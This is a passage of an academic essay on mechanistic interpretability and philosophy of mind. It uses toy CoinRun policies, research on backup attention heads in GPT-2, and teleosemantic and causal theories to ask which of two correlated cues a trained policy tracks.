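Gong and colleagues' method looks for components that matter more once a chosen primary set, such as the three name movers, is gone. For a candidate u and a primary set S, the score is

score(u) = E(effect of removing u after removing S) − E(effect of removing u from the intact model).

Here E measures the size of an effect on the model's output. It is the variance of the changes in the words' scores, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gives those words, so a change that raises every score equally counts as zero. The method needs two runs of the model for each candidate, plus two that all candidates share.

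We can apply the score to the example policies, with the coin detector as the primary set and the wall detector as the candidate. If E is the squared change in the probability of moving, the score is 1 for the either-cue and backup policies, 0 for the summing policy and −1 for the both-cues policy. The score therefore detects redundancy but can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. It has the opposite sign to the interaction between the two detectors. More generally, Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the removed components.

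They also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can be uninformative. Let q be 1 while the primary component works and 0 after its removal, and let b and n be two other components, each with an activity of 1. Suppose the output is

q + (1 − q)b,

which doesn't involve n. In the intact model q = 1, so the output is 1 whatever b is. Changing b slightly or removing it has no effect, and the same is true of n. The two components have the same activity, the same influence on the output and the same removal effect, so any score based on these measurements must rate them equally. But once the primary component is gone, the output equals b. Removing b now lowers the output to 0, while removing n still does nothing.

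In Gong and colleagues' example, b is fully active, though they call it a dormant backup. Multiplying out the formula gives q + b − qb, which is symmetric in q and b, so either could be called the backup. Their example therefore has the structure of the either-cue policy, not the backup policy.

To test the method, they ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen known backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

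| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method using only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with the wrong primary set | about 0.40 |

The last row uses 16 sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets as the most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and effect on the output. The method failed with these sets, so its success depended on removing the right heads.

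Its top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, but the selected heads still mattered. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the top eight at their outputs from the intact model, which lowered the margin by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight known backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with large variation between trials. Adding the top eight to a circuit without backups also roughly halved the error in the circuit's response to losing the name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24.

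Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers, so testing against their list risked circularity. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled another list of five backups using only measurements from the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list.

The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. The score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the method helped complete circuits for induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier). The heads it identified worked better than random heads in all eight, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

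Real backups can also be detected in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength tracked that of the name movers across prompts identified backups with an ROC-AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the indirect object gave 0.96. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only a few measurements of each component in isolation.

### Counterweights in the intact model

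In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair comes from components that already oppose a signal in the intact model. Removing the signal weakens their opposition, which experimenters mistake for a response to damage.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it on a scale λ. At λ = 1 a core neuron has its normal activity, at −1 it has its activity for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. They found that a later component's contribution to the right answer followed roughly a straight line,

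E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is its contribution at λ = 0. They call a component with a negative slope γ a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows how this can look like repair. For true statements, its own value is −0.33 and its slope is −0.73, so it contributes −1.06 at normal signal strength and −0.33 at λ = 0. Its contribution therefore rises by 0.73 when the signal disappears, although the neuron opposes the right answer in both cases. The same is true of the example neurons from the other three models.

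This account could also explain why self-repair looks noisy. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average corresponds to a different λ for each pair of prompts, so the same counterweight relaxes by different amounts. For one of GPT-2's name movers, setting the output to its average put λ outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of pairs, and the linear relationship no longer holds outside that range.

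The slopes were also partly predictable from the model's weights. Within each model, the slopes' sizes had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with how well the core's output matched what the later component reads. This doesn't favour counterweights over backups, because a backup's ability to take over would also be built into the weights, which don't change when a component is removed.

Ahmad and colleagues then varied the signal of two name movers in the Mary and John task and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head that suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. The slopes of the five heads they list as backups total only −0.31. They conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model.

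### Evidence for backups and for counterweights

The two explanations overlap, because Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight only by its negative slope. The toy backup policy's wall detector also fits this definition, since with a wall in view its activity is 1 − C, which falls linearly as the coin signal C rises from 0 to 1. The third name mover, in a later layer than the other two, also had a negative slope. So a negative slope doesn't rule out that a component is a backup.

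The evidence favours a gradual response over a switch. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output to zero in four equal steps and measured how much additional damage removing a backup caused. The average damage rose almost exactly linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. However, an average could also rise smoothly if each backup switched on at a different level for each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues also report averages, and they acknowledge that their tests at intermediate signal strengths show a smooth response but do not prove that it is linear.

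A better way to separate the explanations is to check whether a component supports or opposes the right answer, because one that only opposes it can't replace a lost contribution. The eight known backups together supported "Mary" in the intact model, and their support tripled when the name movers were removed, which fits the backup explanation. The other 133 heads together opposed "Mary" until the name movers were removed. This mostly fits the counterweight explanation, although these heads then slightly favoured "Mary". Both processes therefore seem to operate in GPT-2 small, and to a similar extent. These figures count only direct contributions. Ahmad and colleagues prefer to include influence through later layers, which could change whether some heads count as supporting or opposing "Mary".

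The two studies appear to disagree about head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues found that its direct support for "Mary" rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response when they varied the name movers' signal, possibly because they changed which name the name movers write, whereas Gong and colleagues stopped them from writing any name. If a backup responds to the absence of a name, only removal would activate it. Applying both interventions to the same heads and measuring the results the same way, prompt by prompt, would test this.

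### Breaking an answer and sustaining it

Yavuz found that two subsets of neurons with none in common could each switch a model's answer, which means that altering either subset is enough to break the right answer. This isn't evidence of backup pathways, because redundancy would require either subset to be enough to sustain the right answer.

The finding is evidence against redundancy between the two subsets. If altering subset A changes the answer while subset B is untouched, then B couldn't sustain the answer against that change. The both-cues policy behaves the same way, since removing either cue stops the behaviour. If the subsets were redundant, altering either one alone would leave the answer unchanged, and altering both would change it.

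A small margin is enough to produce Yavuz's result. If the right answer leads by 3.5 and altering any one of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1, altering any four reverses the preference. The 12 neurons therefore form three separate groups that can each reverse it, even if no neuron duplicates another.

The alterations also did more than remove information. Copying in activations from the simpler question typically raised the score of that question's answer, such as Simba, by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's score by 3.7. Activations from unrelated questions also typically cut the right answer's lead by 85% or more, so part of the effect was general disruption. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the scores alone, without checking what text the models would write. In one model, four small subsets for the *Lion King* question were checked this way. Each produced "Simba", but all four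 shared the same two neurons.

### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched directly for a backup circuit. They studied how four models choose between animate and inanimate words. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by one like "storm". In each model they found a circuit that could restore at least 85% of the difference in preference between such sentences. The circuit contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models.

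Only a small part of each circuit was indispensable. Replacing the activity of the 20 highest-ranked connections with their activity from the other sentence eliminated more than 90% of the effect. No other group of 20 tested eliminated nearly as much. When these 20 connections were deleted, the best new circuit found among the remaining connections restored less than 6% of the effect. When the entire original circuit was deleted, the best new one restored less than 0.05%.

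This is good evidence against a compact backup for the whole task. Punzo and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that a different search would find. Redundant routes could also share a first step. One of the highest-scoring connections in the circuit leads from the input to the first feed-forward layer, and deleting it would disable any later routes that depend on it.

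### Overdetermination since 2024

Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Both routes must be active in the intact model, and each must be strong enough to produce the answer alone, so backups that take over only after damage don't count.

The Mary and John task doesn't seem to be an example. If we apply the freezing test to the average contributions in the table, removing the name movers and holding everything else at its intact value, the margin would be 2.57 − 2.52 = 0.05, so "Mary" would score barely higher than "John". The backups support "Mary" in the intact model, but the other 133 heads outweigh them. On average, then, the name movers determined the answer, just as the coin caused the backup policy's movement, though individual prompts may differ.

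Sen Sharma and colleagues' programming experiment comes closer to showing a backup pathway. The model mostly succeeded when only the 122 goal heads could read the task, and also when only the remaining heads could. But these results don't establish whether the remaining heads always carry the task or do so only when the 122 can't read it.

Chen and colleagues' search for OR gates relies on denoising, so it would miss a backup that was idle in the intact model. The connections it finds are therefore good candidates for overdetermination, at least of some intermediate step. Neither study fully provides the demonstration that Mueller found missing, which would require identifying two complete routes, recording both in the intact model, and showing that either one produces the answer at its recorded strength when the other is removed.

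### From redundant components to redundant cues

Even a complete demonstration of backup pathways might show only that the model has redundant components. The name movers and their backups all attend to the same word, "Mary", and copy it, so they rely on the same cue. Redundant cues would be different facts about the input, each of which could lead the model to the answer on its own.

The sentences in the Mary and John task contain two such cues. In Gong and colleagues' main template, the correct name is both the only one that occurs once and the first to appear. Changing the names would separate these cues.

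| Names in the sentence | Occurs only once | Comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John went; John gave | Mary | Mary |
| John and Mary went; John gave | Mary | John |
| Mary and John went; Peter gave | Mary, John and Peter | Mary |

In the last row, repetition no longer favours any name, so a preference for "Mary" over "John" would suggest that order is enough to guide the model. It is harder to test whether repetition is enough, because one of the names has to come first. Reversing the order, as in the middle row, makes the cues conflict instead of removing the order cue.

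The models that Yang and colleagues trained to use tools would be easier to test. A factual question and an irrelevant tag both encouraged web searches, and an experimenter can change either without the other. The experimenter would first check how often each cue alone leads to a search, then find the components that carry each cue and silence them on tagged factual questions. If the cues have redundant routes, the model should keep searching when only one route is silenced and stop when both are. The experimenter should intervene before the two routes meet, because both cues may act through the same final components. Those components could have many backups even if the model relied on only one cue.

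## Does training history pick out one cue?

Every test so far has examined the finished policy. We could instead use the historical sense of "tracks" and ask which cue training shaped the policy to respond to. Philosophers of biology have studied this idea closely, because evolution also acts on pairs of correlated features.

### Selection of and selection for

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it have higher average fitness than those without it, but there is selection for the trait only if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. A trait that merely accompanies a useful one therefore undergoes selection *of* but not selection *for*.

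Sober's illustration, from *The Nature of Selection* (1984), is a toy that belonged to his son, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the cylinder, the smallest balls inside end up lowest. *From Toys to Games* describes the balls as differing in colour as well as size. Suppose that the smallest balls are all green and none of the others are. The toy then selects green balls as reliably as it selects small ones, but only size explains why they fall through. A small red ball would also have fallen, and a large green one would have stuck.

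This distinction is enough to identify the cue when a policy has only one route. In the coin-only policy, the response to the coin caused every rewarded movement, so training selected for that response. The wall was also present each time, like the balls' colour, but the policy didn't respond to it. In the wall-only policy, the response to the wall caused the movements, so training selected for that response, even though the reward came from touching the coin.

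The either-cue policy is like a sorting toy in which each disc also has a trapdoor that a colour sensor opens for green balls. Small green balls have two ways down, so we can't say that only their size explains the result. Similarly, both of the policy's detectors were active in the training levels that shaped it, and each one's signal pushed the agent towards the reward.

Sober counts an organism's other traits as part of the environment in which selection acts, and a policy's other routes can be treated the same way. A wall route makes the difference between success and failure for a policy that has no working coin route yet, but adds no reward for one that already follows the coin perfectly. Training may therefore have selected for the wall response early on but not later. If the two routes grew together while neither was strong enough alone, training selected for both.

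### Flies or black specks

Sober was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who doubted that natural selection could favour one of two features over the other when they always occur together. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor considers a frog that snaps at flies. Most of the small black specks that fly past the frog are flies, so a frog that snaps at specks eats as well as one that snaps at flies. The disjunction problem, as Fodor calls it, is whether the state in the frog's brain represents flies or flies-or-black-specks.

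What a state represents determines what counts as an error. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if its internal state represents flies, but not if that state represents flies or black specks. The same is true of the signal that starts the either-cue policy's movement. When there is a wall but no coin, the signal is false if it means "coin", but true if it means "wall" or "coin or wall".

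Fodor objects that selection works only on what actually happens. If all the flies in a place are black specks, selecting frogs that catch flies also selects frogs that catch black specks. To claim that the selection was for catching flies, we have to add a counterfactual, such as that these frogs would not have prospered if the specks had been pellets. Fodor thinks this counterfactual could be the relevant one only if the selector had an aim or if there were laws about which traits are fitter. A gardener who breeds zinnias for sale selects for their market value, even if the plants that sell best all have elaborate roots, because she wants to make money, but natural selection has no aim. Fodor also denies that there are any such laws, since being big is good for some creatures and being small is good for others.

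Sober answers that if the toy's mechanism determines which feature it sorts by, as Fodor agrees it does, then mechanisms in nature could do the same. Sober also thinks that once we specify the environment, there are laws of the right kind, such as the mathematical models that predict when selection will favour equal numbers of sons and daughters.

Sober's reply is especially strong for trained policies, because the training code is a mechanism that we can inspect and run again. The CoinRun code shows that a wall without a coin would have earned nothing. But this only establishes what counted as success, and a policy can succeed by using a different cue. Unlike natural selection, the designers select with an aim, but that aim affected the policy only through the rewards and the levels. The gardener would notice a zinnia that didn't sell, whereas the CoinRun designers couldn't have noticed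 a wall-only policy from their levels, because it collected every coin. Their aim explains why we call the coin the target, but it doesn't show that the policy follows the coin.

The frog's case also differs from ours because the frog has one detector, and "fly" and "black speck" are two descriptions of what sets it off. In *A Tale of Two Froggies*, Allen argues that the word "or" adds nothing to the description of the frog's signal, since "nutritious or not nutritious things that cause the signal" means "things that cause the signal". In the either-cue policy, the "or" corresponds to something real, because there are two detectors.

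### Dretske, Millikan and Neander

Teleological theories of content hold that what a state represents depends on its function, which most of them derive from a history of natural selection or learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes the versions developed by Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. These versions differ on what our policies represent.

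On Dretske's account, one state indicates another if the first guarantees the second under suitable conditions, and a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In training, the coin and the wall always appeared together, so a detector for either one indicated both.

Dretske saw a related difficulty in ocean bacteria whose internal magnets guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. The magnets' function could be to indicate oxygen-free conditions or simply magnetic north. Adding a light sensor wouldn't help, because the function could then be to indicate "magnetic north or reduced light". In 1986 he proposed requiring that the creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant feature, so that there would be no fixed list of nearer cues for its internal state to represent.

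A policy may meet this requirement while it is still training, because it could learn to use any visible sign of the reward as a new cue. The state would then represent what the cues are signs of, presumably the coin, and the sight of the coin and the sight of the wall would be two of those cues. But when training stops, the weights are fixed and the policy can't learn a third cue, so "coin or wall" is again a candidate for what the state represents. Philosophers dispute whether Dretske's requirement works even for animals, and he later seems to have dropped it as a general condition.

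For Millikan, a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it. A representation passes from a producer, such as the frog's visual system, to a consumer, such as the system that shoots out the tongue. Its content is the condition that explains how the consumer succeeded on the past occasions that led to the consumer's survival. The frog's tongue succeeded when there was food, so the state represents frog food. The either-cue policy's consumer is the part that turns a signal into movement, and moving right succeeded when there was a coin to touch. Both detectors therefore represent the coin, and the policy misrepresents its surroundings if it moves in response to a wall when no coin is nearby.

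This gives a single answer, the one the designers would want. But Millikan's theory gives the same answer for the wall-only policy, which never responds to coins. Paul Pietroski raised this kind of objection with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets the kimu see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in the kimu represents the absence of snorf. Yet if we plant a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk to it. The CoinRun agents that ran past coins in the open behaved much like the kimu. Millikan accepts the result and distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it, but someone who wants to predict where the agent will go needs to know which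 property causes the state.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea's related account also focuses on success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that, on this account, an outcome counts as successful if outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the behaviour in the past. For CoinRun, that outcome is touching the coin. Shea also requires a representational system to produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes just qualifies. By this standard, the toy coin-only policy would fail and the either-cue policy would just qualify.

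Neander instead asks what a sensory system was selected to respond to. The frog's eye doesn't respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it to do so. Its state represents something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, the coin detector represents a coin and the wall detector represents a wall.

It is harder to say what the either-cue policy's final movement signal represents, because either detector can produce it. Under Neander's rule for choosing between several causes of a state, a visual state represents an object rather than the light it reflects, because the eye responds to the light as a means of responding to the object. But the coin does not affect the detector through the wall. The level generator placed both, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either one.

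| Policy | Millikan: condition for success | Neander: what each detector responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-only | Coin | Coin |
| Wall-only | Coin | Wall |
| Either-cue | Coin, for both detectors | Coin for one detector, wall for the other |
| Backup | Coin | Coin |

The backup policy's wall detector was never active in training, so it has no entry, no past success and no selected response.

Millikan and Neander disagree partly because selection favours whole chains of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake, which let them graze on higher ground and so improved their health. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. The coin detector likewise led to movement, then contact with the coin, then reward. Neander picks the event that starts the chain, while Millikan picks the condition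 that lets it succeed.

According to the encyclopedia, current theories are well equipped to handle Fodor's problem, but *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that thirty years of attempts have left some of the most important objections unanswered. Allen suggests that different theories of content may suit different explanatory aims. That seems right for policies. The coin's role in past success explains why training kept a route, but to predict when the detector will next fire, we look at what triggers it.

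### What a training record could add

Researchers can see which response formed first by saving copies of a policy throughout training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, did this with an agent that had to reach cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later in training it always headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and later still it went directly to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and an estimate of the policy's complexity rose, as their theory of learning predicts.

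The agent therefore learned to go to the corner first, but by the end of training it went to the cheese. It would be a mistake to say that it still tracks the corner because it learned to follow the corner first. Similarly, penguins' flippers evolved from wings but no longer have the function of flight, which is why some philosophers define a function by recent selection. Recent training clearly favoured the cheese in this experiment, because most episodes separated it from the corner. In CoinRun no level separated the cues, so recent training gives no such reason to prefer one.

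We could also add up how much each cue changed the weights. In the linear model, if both weights start at zero and there is no penalty, the total of a weight's updates is its final value, so we can read the totals from the finished policy without the training record. The record is more useful if the weights started elsewhere, or if training later removed something it had built. The two cues' contributions are also hard to separate, because a growing wall route can leave the coin route with few updates.

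Some updates may be unrelated to increasing reward. For example, a penalty on squared weights can shift weight from the coin cue to the wall cue even after the policy earns full reward using the coin alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to artificial selection and holds that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss. If the loss includes the penalty, part of the function of the weights on the wall cue could be to keep the policy's weights small overall.

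### The same weights by different routes

Suppose an agent moves right if w₁C + w₂W is greater than ½, where C is 1 if a coin is visible, W is 1 if a wall is visible, and each is otherwise 0. A simple learning rule raises the weight of every visible cue by 1 if the agent fails to move, and changes nothing if it moves. In run A, the random starting weights are 0 for the coin and 1 for the wall. The first level has a coin but no wall, so the agent stays put and the coin's weight rises to 1. In run B, the starting weights are swapped and the first level has a wall but no coin, so the wall's weight rises to 1. In run C, both weights start at 0 and the first level has both cues, so both weights rise to 1.

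| Run | Starting weights (coin, wall) | First level | Update | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | Coin alone | +1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | Wall alone | 0, +1 | 1, 1 |
| C | 0, 0 | Coin and wall | +1, +1 | 1, 1 |

From then on, every level contains both cues. The agent always moves, so the weights never change. All three runs produce the same either-cue policy, and no behavioural test, recording or ablation could distinguish them.

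Yet training built only the coin response in run A and only the wall response in run B, and the other response in each run was an accident of the starting weights. If a function requires a history of selection, run A's policy tracks the coin, run B's tracks the wall, and run C's tracks both. Some versions of the theory would reduce this difference by allowing a part to gain a function by remaining useful. The accidental wall response in run A might then gain one during the later levels. But removing that response at any point in those levels would have changed nothing, so it is unclear whether it was useful.

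Philosophers know this problem from Swampman, an exact physical replica of the philosopher Donald Davidson formed by a chance collision of particles. Swampman would talk just like Davidson, but he has no history of selection or learning, so on standard teleological theories his brain states represent nothing. Some defenders reply that the intuition that they do represent things is mistaken, because representing is a historical matter, like being someone's offspring. David Papineau replies that the theory concerns the actual world, so a merely possible replica doesn't threaten it. His reply helps little here, because anyone could carry out runs A and B. Defenders can still give the first reply, but they must then accept that two policies can track different things even though no examination of the policies could reveal the difference.

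Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, has studied when different data can lead to the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) calls two datasets forgeable if each can reproduce the training steps of the other. When the match is exact, training on either dataset can reach the same set of models. According to *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model's owner could therefore hand over a full history of updates that seems to prove someone's data was not used, even though training on that data would have produced an identical history.

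We can forge run C's record of weight changes in the same way. We start with both weights at zero and show the agent two levels before updating, one with only a coin and one with only a wall. The agent fails in both, and the combined update is again +1 for each weight. This record is identical to run C's, even though the cues always appeared together in run C and never appeared together in the levels that produced this update. To know which cues shaped the policy, we would also need a trustworthy record of the levels.

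Exact coincidences of this kind should be rare in large networks. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites earlier work showing that small rounding errors can grow during training and make exact forging unrealistic. It also proves, for linear regression and one-layer networks, that the set of data that can imitate an update to within ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε. In practice, two policies with different histories will usually differ somewhere in their weights, and the history can suggest where to look. For example, a record like that of Elliott and colleagues would justify searching the finished agent for a surviving corner route.

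*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that history is the wrong basis for functions in AI systems, because researchers usually want to explain how a model's parts contribute to the tasks people use it for now. It proposes "deployment functions", which come from the intentions of the people who design, deploy or use a system. A part can have such a function even if nobody understands it. The Romans didn't know about the microscopic mineral structures that made their concrete durable in seawater, but the minerals still had the function of forming those structures. On this view, the wall detector has the same function in the agents from runs A, B and C if people use those agents for the same purpose. If people use them to collect coins, the detector helps only while the coins are next to the wall.

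## Is there a fact about which cue is tracked?

Suppose we set history aside and know how the finished either-cue and backup policies respond to each of the four inputs, how their detectors are connected, and which detectors are active when both cues are in view. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about which cue each policy tracks. They might say that the internal structure determines the answer, that the policy tracks each cue, that it tracks only the two together, that there is no fact of the matter, or that the question is incomplete.

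### The coin, with the wall in reserve

The case for relying on structure is strongest for the backup policy. *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer, 2003) finds wide agreement, among theories that otherwise differ, that a preempting cause starts a process that reaches the effect, while the backup's process stops early. Billy's late rock, for example, never hits the bottle. In the backup policy, the wall's process stops at the wall detector, which the coin detector has switched off. The policy therefore follows the coin and uses the wall only as a backup.

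This fits the earlier experiments, in which the policy kept moving when the coin disappeared but stopped if we also froze the wall detector. The words "in reserve" are essential because someone told only that the policy follows the coin would expect it to stop when the coin disappeared.

The either-cue policy has two complete processes, so its structure doesn't single out a cue, but a small change in the wiring could. Suppose the movement decision reads the coin detector first, and reads the wall detector only if the coin detector is off. Many programming languages evaluate "or" this way. With both cues in view, both detectors are active, but nothing reads the wall detector's output. The wall's process stops at the last step, so this is another backup policy. Recording the detectors wouldn't reveal this, and neither would freezing the wall detector, because its recorded value is 1. We would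 have to record whether the decision reads the wall detector's output.

### Each cue on its own

Schaffer is mainly concerned with symmetric overdetermination, as when two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment. He defends individualism, the view that each throw caused the window to break, against collectivism, the view that only the two throws together did. For the either-cue policy, individualism implies that the coin and the wall each caused the movement.

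One argument is that each throw does what we expect of a cause. If we know that one rock has been thrown, we can predict that the window will break, and we can later explain the damage by mentioning that rock. Similarly, if we know there is a coin, we can predict that the either-cue policy will move without checking for a wall. Schaffer adds that each throw gives some control over the result, since a harder throw would have broken the window more forcefully. This point applies less well to the policy, because its movement is all or nothing and doesn't stop when only the coin disappears.

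Schaffer also argues that a complete process connects each throw to the broken window. He proposes that an earlier, distinct event is a cause if such a process connects it to the effect and wouldn't have occurred without it. The second condition excludes irrelevant events, such as painting a rock purple before someone else throws it. A complete process leads from the painting to the broken window, but an unpainted rock would have followed the same route. Both cues pass this test in the either-cue policy, but only the coin passes in the backup policy. This is Schaffer's most useful argument for our purposes because we can check it by recording signals and cutting connections.

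Ordinary language also gives individualism some support. Schaffer discusses an example from Louis Loeb, in which someone recalls an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it. We would still say the person remembered the name, even though the whisper would have been enough for them to know it. Remembering requires that the earlier knowledge cause the present knowledge, so the memory must count as a cause. If "tracking" works like "remembering", an agent can track a coin even when a wall would have led it to the same place.

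Individualism implies a great many causes. Schaffer points out that when a large rock breaks a window, its eastern and western halves may each have been enough to break it. Similarly, either the top or bottom half of a coin might be enough to activate the coin detector. We could accept that each half caused the movement, but listing both would rarely help predict what the agent will do. The coin and the wall are worth listing separately because new levels can place them apart.

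A more serious objection, from Swanson's *Indeterminacy in Causation*, is that individualism makes overdetermination look too much like joint causation. Suppose another window breaks only if two rocks hit it. Each throw is again a cause, but now stopping either rock would save the window. Likewise, individualism counts both cues as causes of the movement in both policies, even though removing the coin stops the both-cues policy and not the either-cue policy. Schaffer could add that each cue was sufficient in the either-cue policy and necessary in the both-cues policy. That is true, but we would then be predicting the difference from what he added, rather than from the claim that both cues were causes.

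### Only the two together

Collectivism does better on this point. We can define a variable V that is 1 if there is a coin or a wall and 0 if there is neither. The either-cue policy moves exactly when V is 1. When both cues are present, removing only the coin leaves V at 1, so the policy still moves. Removing both changes V to 0 and stops the movement. If we want to know what we would have to change to stop the movement, V is the natural answer. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the pair of cues is similarly the cause.

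Schaffer notes that a collective cause could be the whole made up of the two events, or the fact that at least one of them happened. Schaffer's argument doesn't depend on which it is, but the choice matters for a policy. If we remove either the coin or the wall, "there is a coin and a wall" becomes false, but "there is a coin or a wall" stays true and the either-cue policy still moves. The collectivist should therefore say that this policy tracks "coin or wall", because "coin and wall" describes the both-cues policy.

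Schaffer objects that collectivism does not explain how the two rocks together could break the window if neither did anything to it. If each rock did contribute some force, that force alone was enough to break the window, so it is hard to deny that each rock was a cause. People may think of the group as the only cause because of how we describe it. We tend to think of nine riflemen as nine causes of a death but of one firing squad as a single cause, even though the shooting is the same. Describing a coin and a wall as "the scene at the end of the level" could likewise lead us to think of them as a single cause.

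A collectivist can reply that V may be a real part of the policy. Suppose both detectors feed a "go" unit that starts the movement. V is then the unit's activity, which we can record or silence. But the unit is active because the detectors are, so accepting it as a cause gives us no reason to deny that the cues are causes too.

V is also useful only if the agent behaves the same way however V came to be 1. If an agent jumped for coins but ran towards walls, knowing that V was 1 wouldn't tell us what the agent would do. In our toy policies, V predicts the behaviour on all four inputs, but like any description that leaves out the detectors, it can't predict the different results of freezing one.

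### No fact of the matter

Swanson rejects the assumption that every causal question has a definite answer. In the main example, two star players, Al and Betty, are on different teams, the Angels and the Brewers, and both teams lose the championship. If Al and Betty had been teammates, their team would have won, but that team could as easily have been the Angels as the Brewers. Swanson thinks it is indeterminate whether their playing on different teams caused the Angels to lose, and likewise for the Brewers. But it is determinate that their playing on different teams caused the fact that both teams lost.

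Perhaps "caused" has several possible precise meanings, and our use of the word doesn't settle which one applies. A claim is then indeterminate if it is true on some of these meanings and false on others, and determinately true if it is true on all of them. For example, it may be indeterminate whether a yellowish leaf is green, although it is determinately true that the leaf is either green or not green. Alternatively, some causal questions might have no determinate answer even if "caused" had a single precise meaning.

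Swanson extends this view to overdetermination. For each rock, it is indeterminate whether it caused the window to break, but the fact that one or the other was thrown determinately did. Likewise, for the either-cue policy, it would be indeterminate whether the coin caused the movement and whether the wall did, but determinate that "coin or wall" did. This lets us predict that removing one cue won't stop the movement. It also distinguishes the either-cue policy from the both-cues policy, where each cue is determinately a cause. In the backup policy, the coin is presumably also determinately the cause, because the two cues don't play equal roles.

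This indeterminacy is different from ignorance. We can use a recording to determine whether we have the backup policy or its mirror image, but in the either-cue policy a recording only shows that both detectors are active. If one cue were still the real cause, there would have to be causal facts that depend on nothing else about the policy. Swanson sets this possibility aside as extremely implausible.

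The argument from Al and Betty doesn't transfer easily to our policies, though. Their case is indeterminate because nothing settles whether the Angels would have won if the two had been teammates. Swanson's most detailed account combines Lewis's 1973 theory with Robert Stalnaker's view that counterfactuals like this one are neither true nor false. For the either-cue policy, all the relevant counterfactuals have definite answers, so the combined theory leaves nothing indeterminate and implies, as Lewis's does, that neither cue was a cause. Swanson also suggests that if two processes couldn't both be complete, it might be indeterminate which one was. But in the either-cue policy we can record both signals reaching the movement decision.

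Redundant cues do make some counterfactuals indeterminate, namely those about what the agent would do if the cues conflicted. The earlier agent, which gives priority to the coin's side, goes right when both cues are on the right. Would it have gone left if the cues had disagreed? It would have if the coin had been moved, but not if the wall had been. Neither change is closer to what actually happened, so the question has no definite answer until we specify which cue moves, even though the agent's response to every arrangement is fixed.

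### Many explanations of one network

Someone might still argue that there is no fact about which cue is tracked, because many explanations can fit a real network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues looked for every explanation of a small XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 circuits that each still gave the right answers when the rest of the network was deleted. They then labelled the units in each circuit with logic gates, in every way consistent with the units' activity. This produced an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

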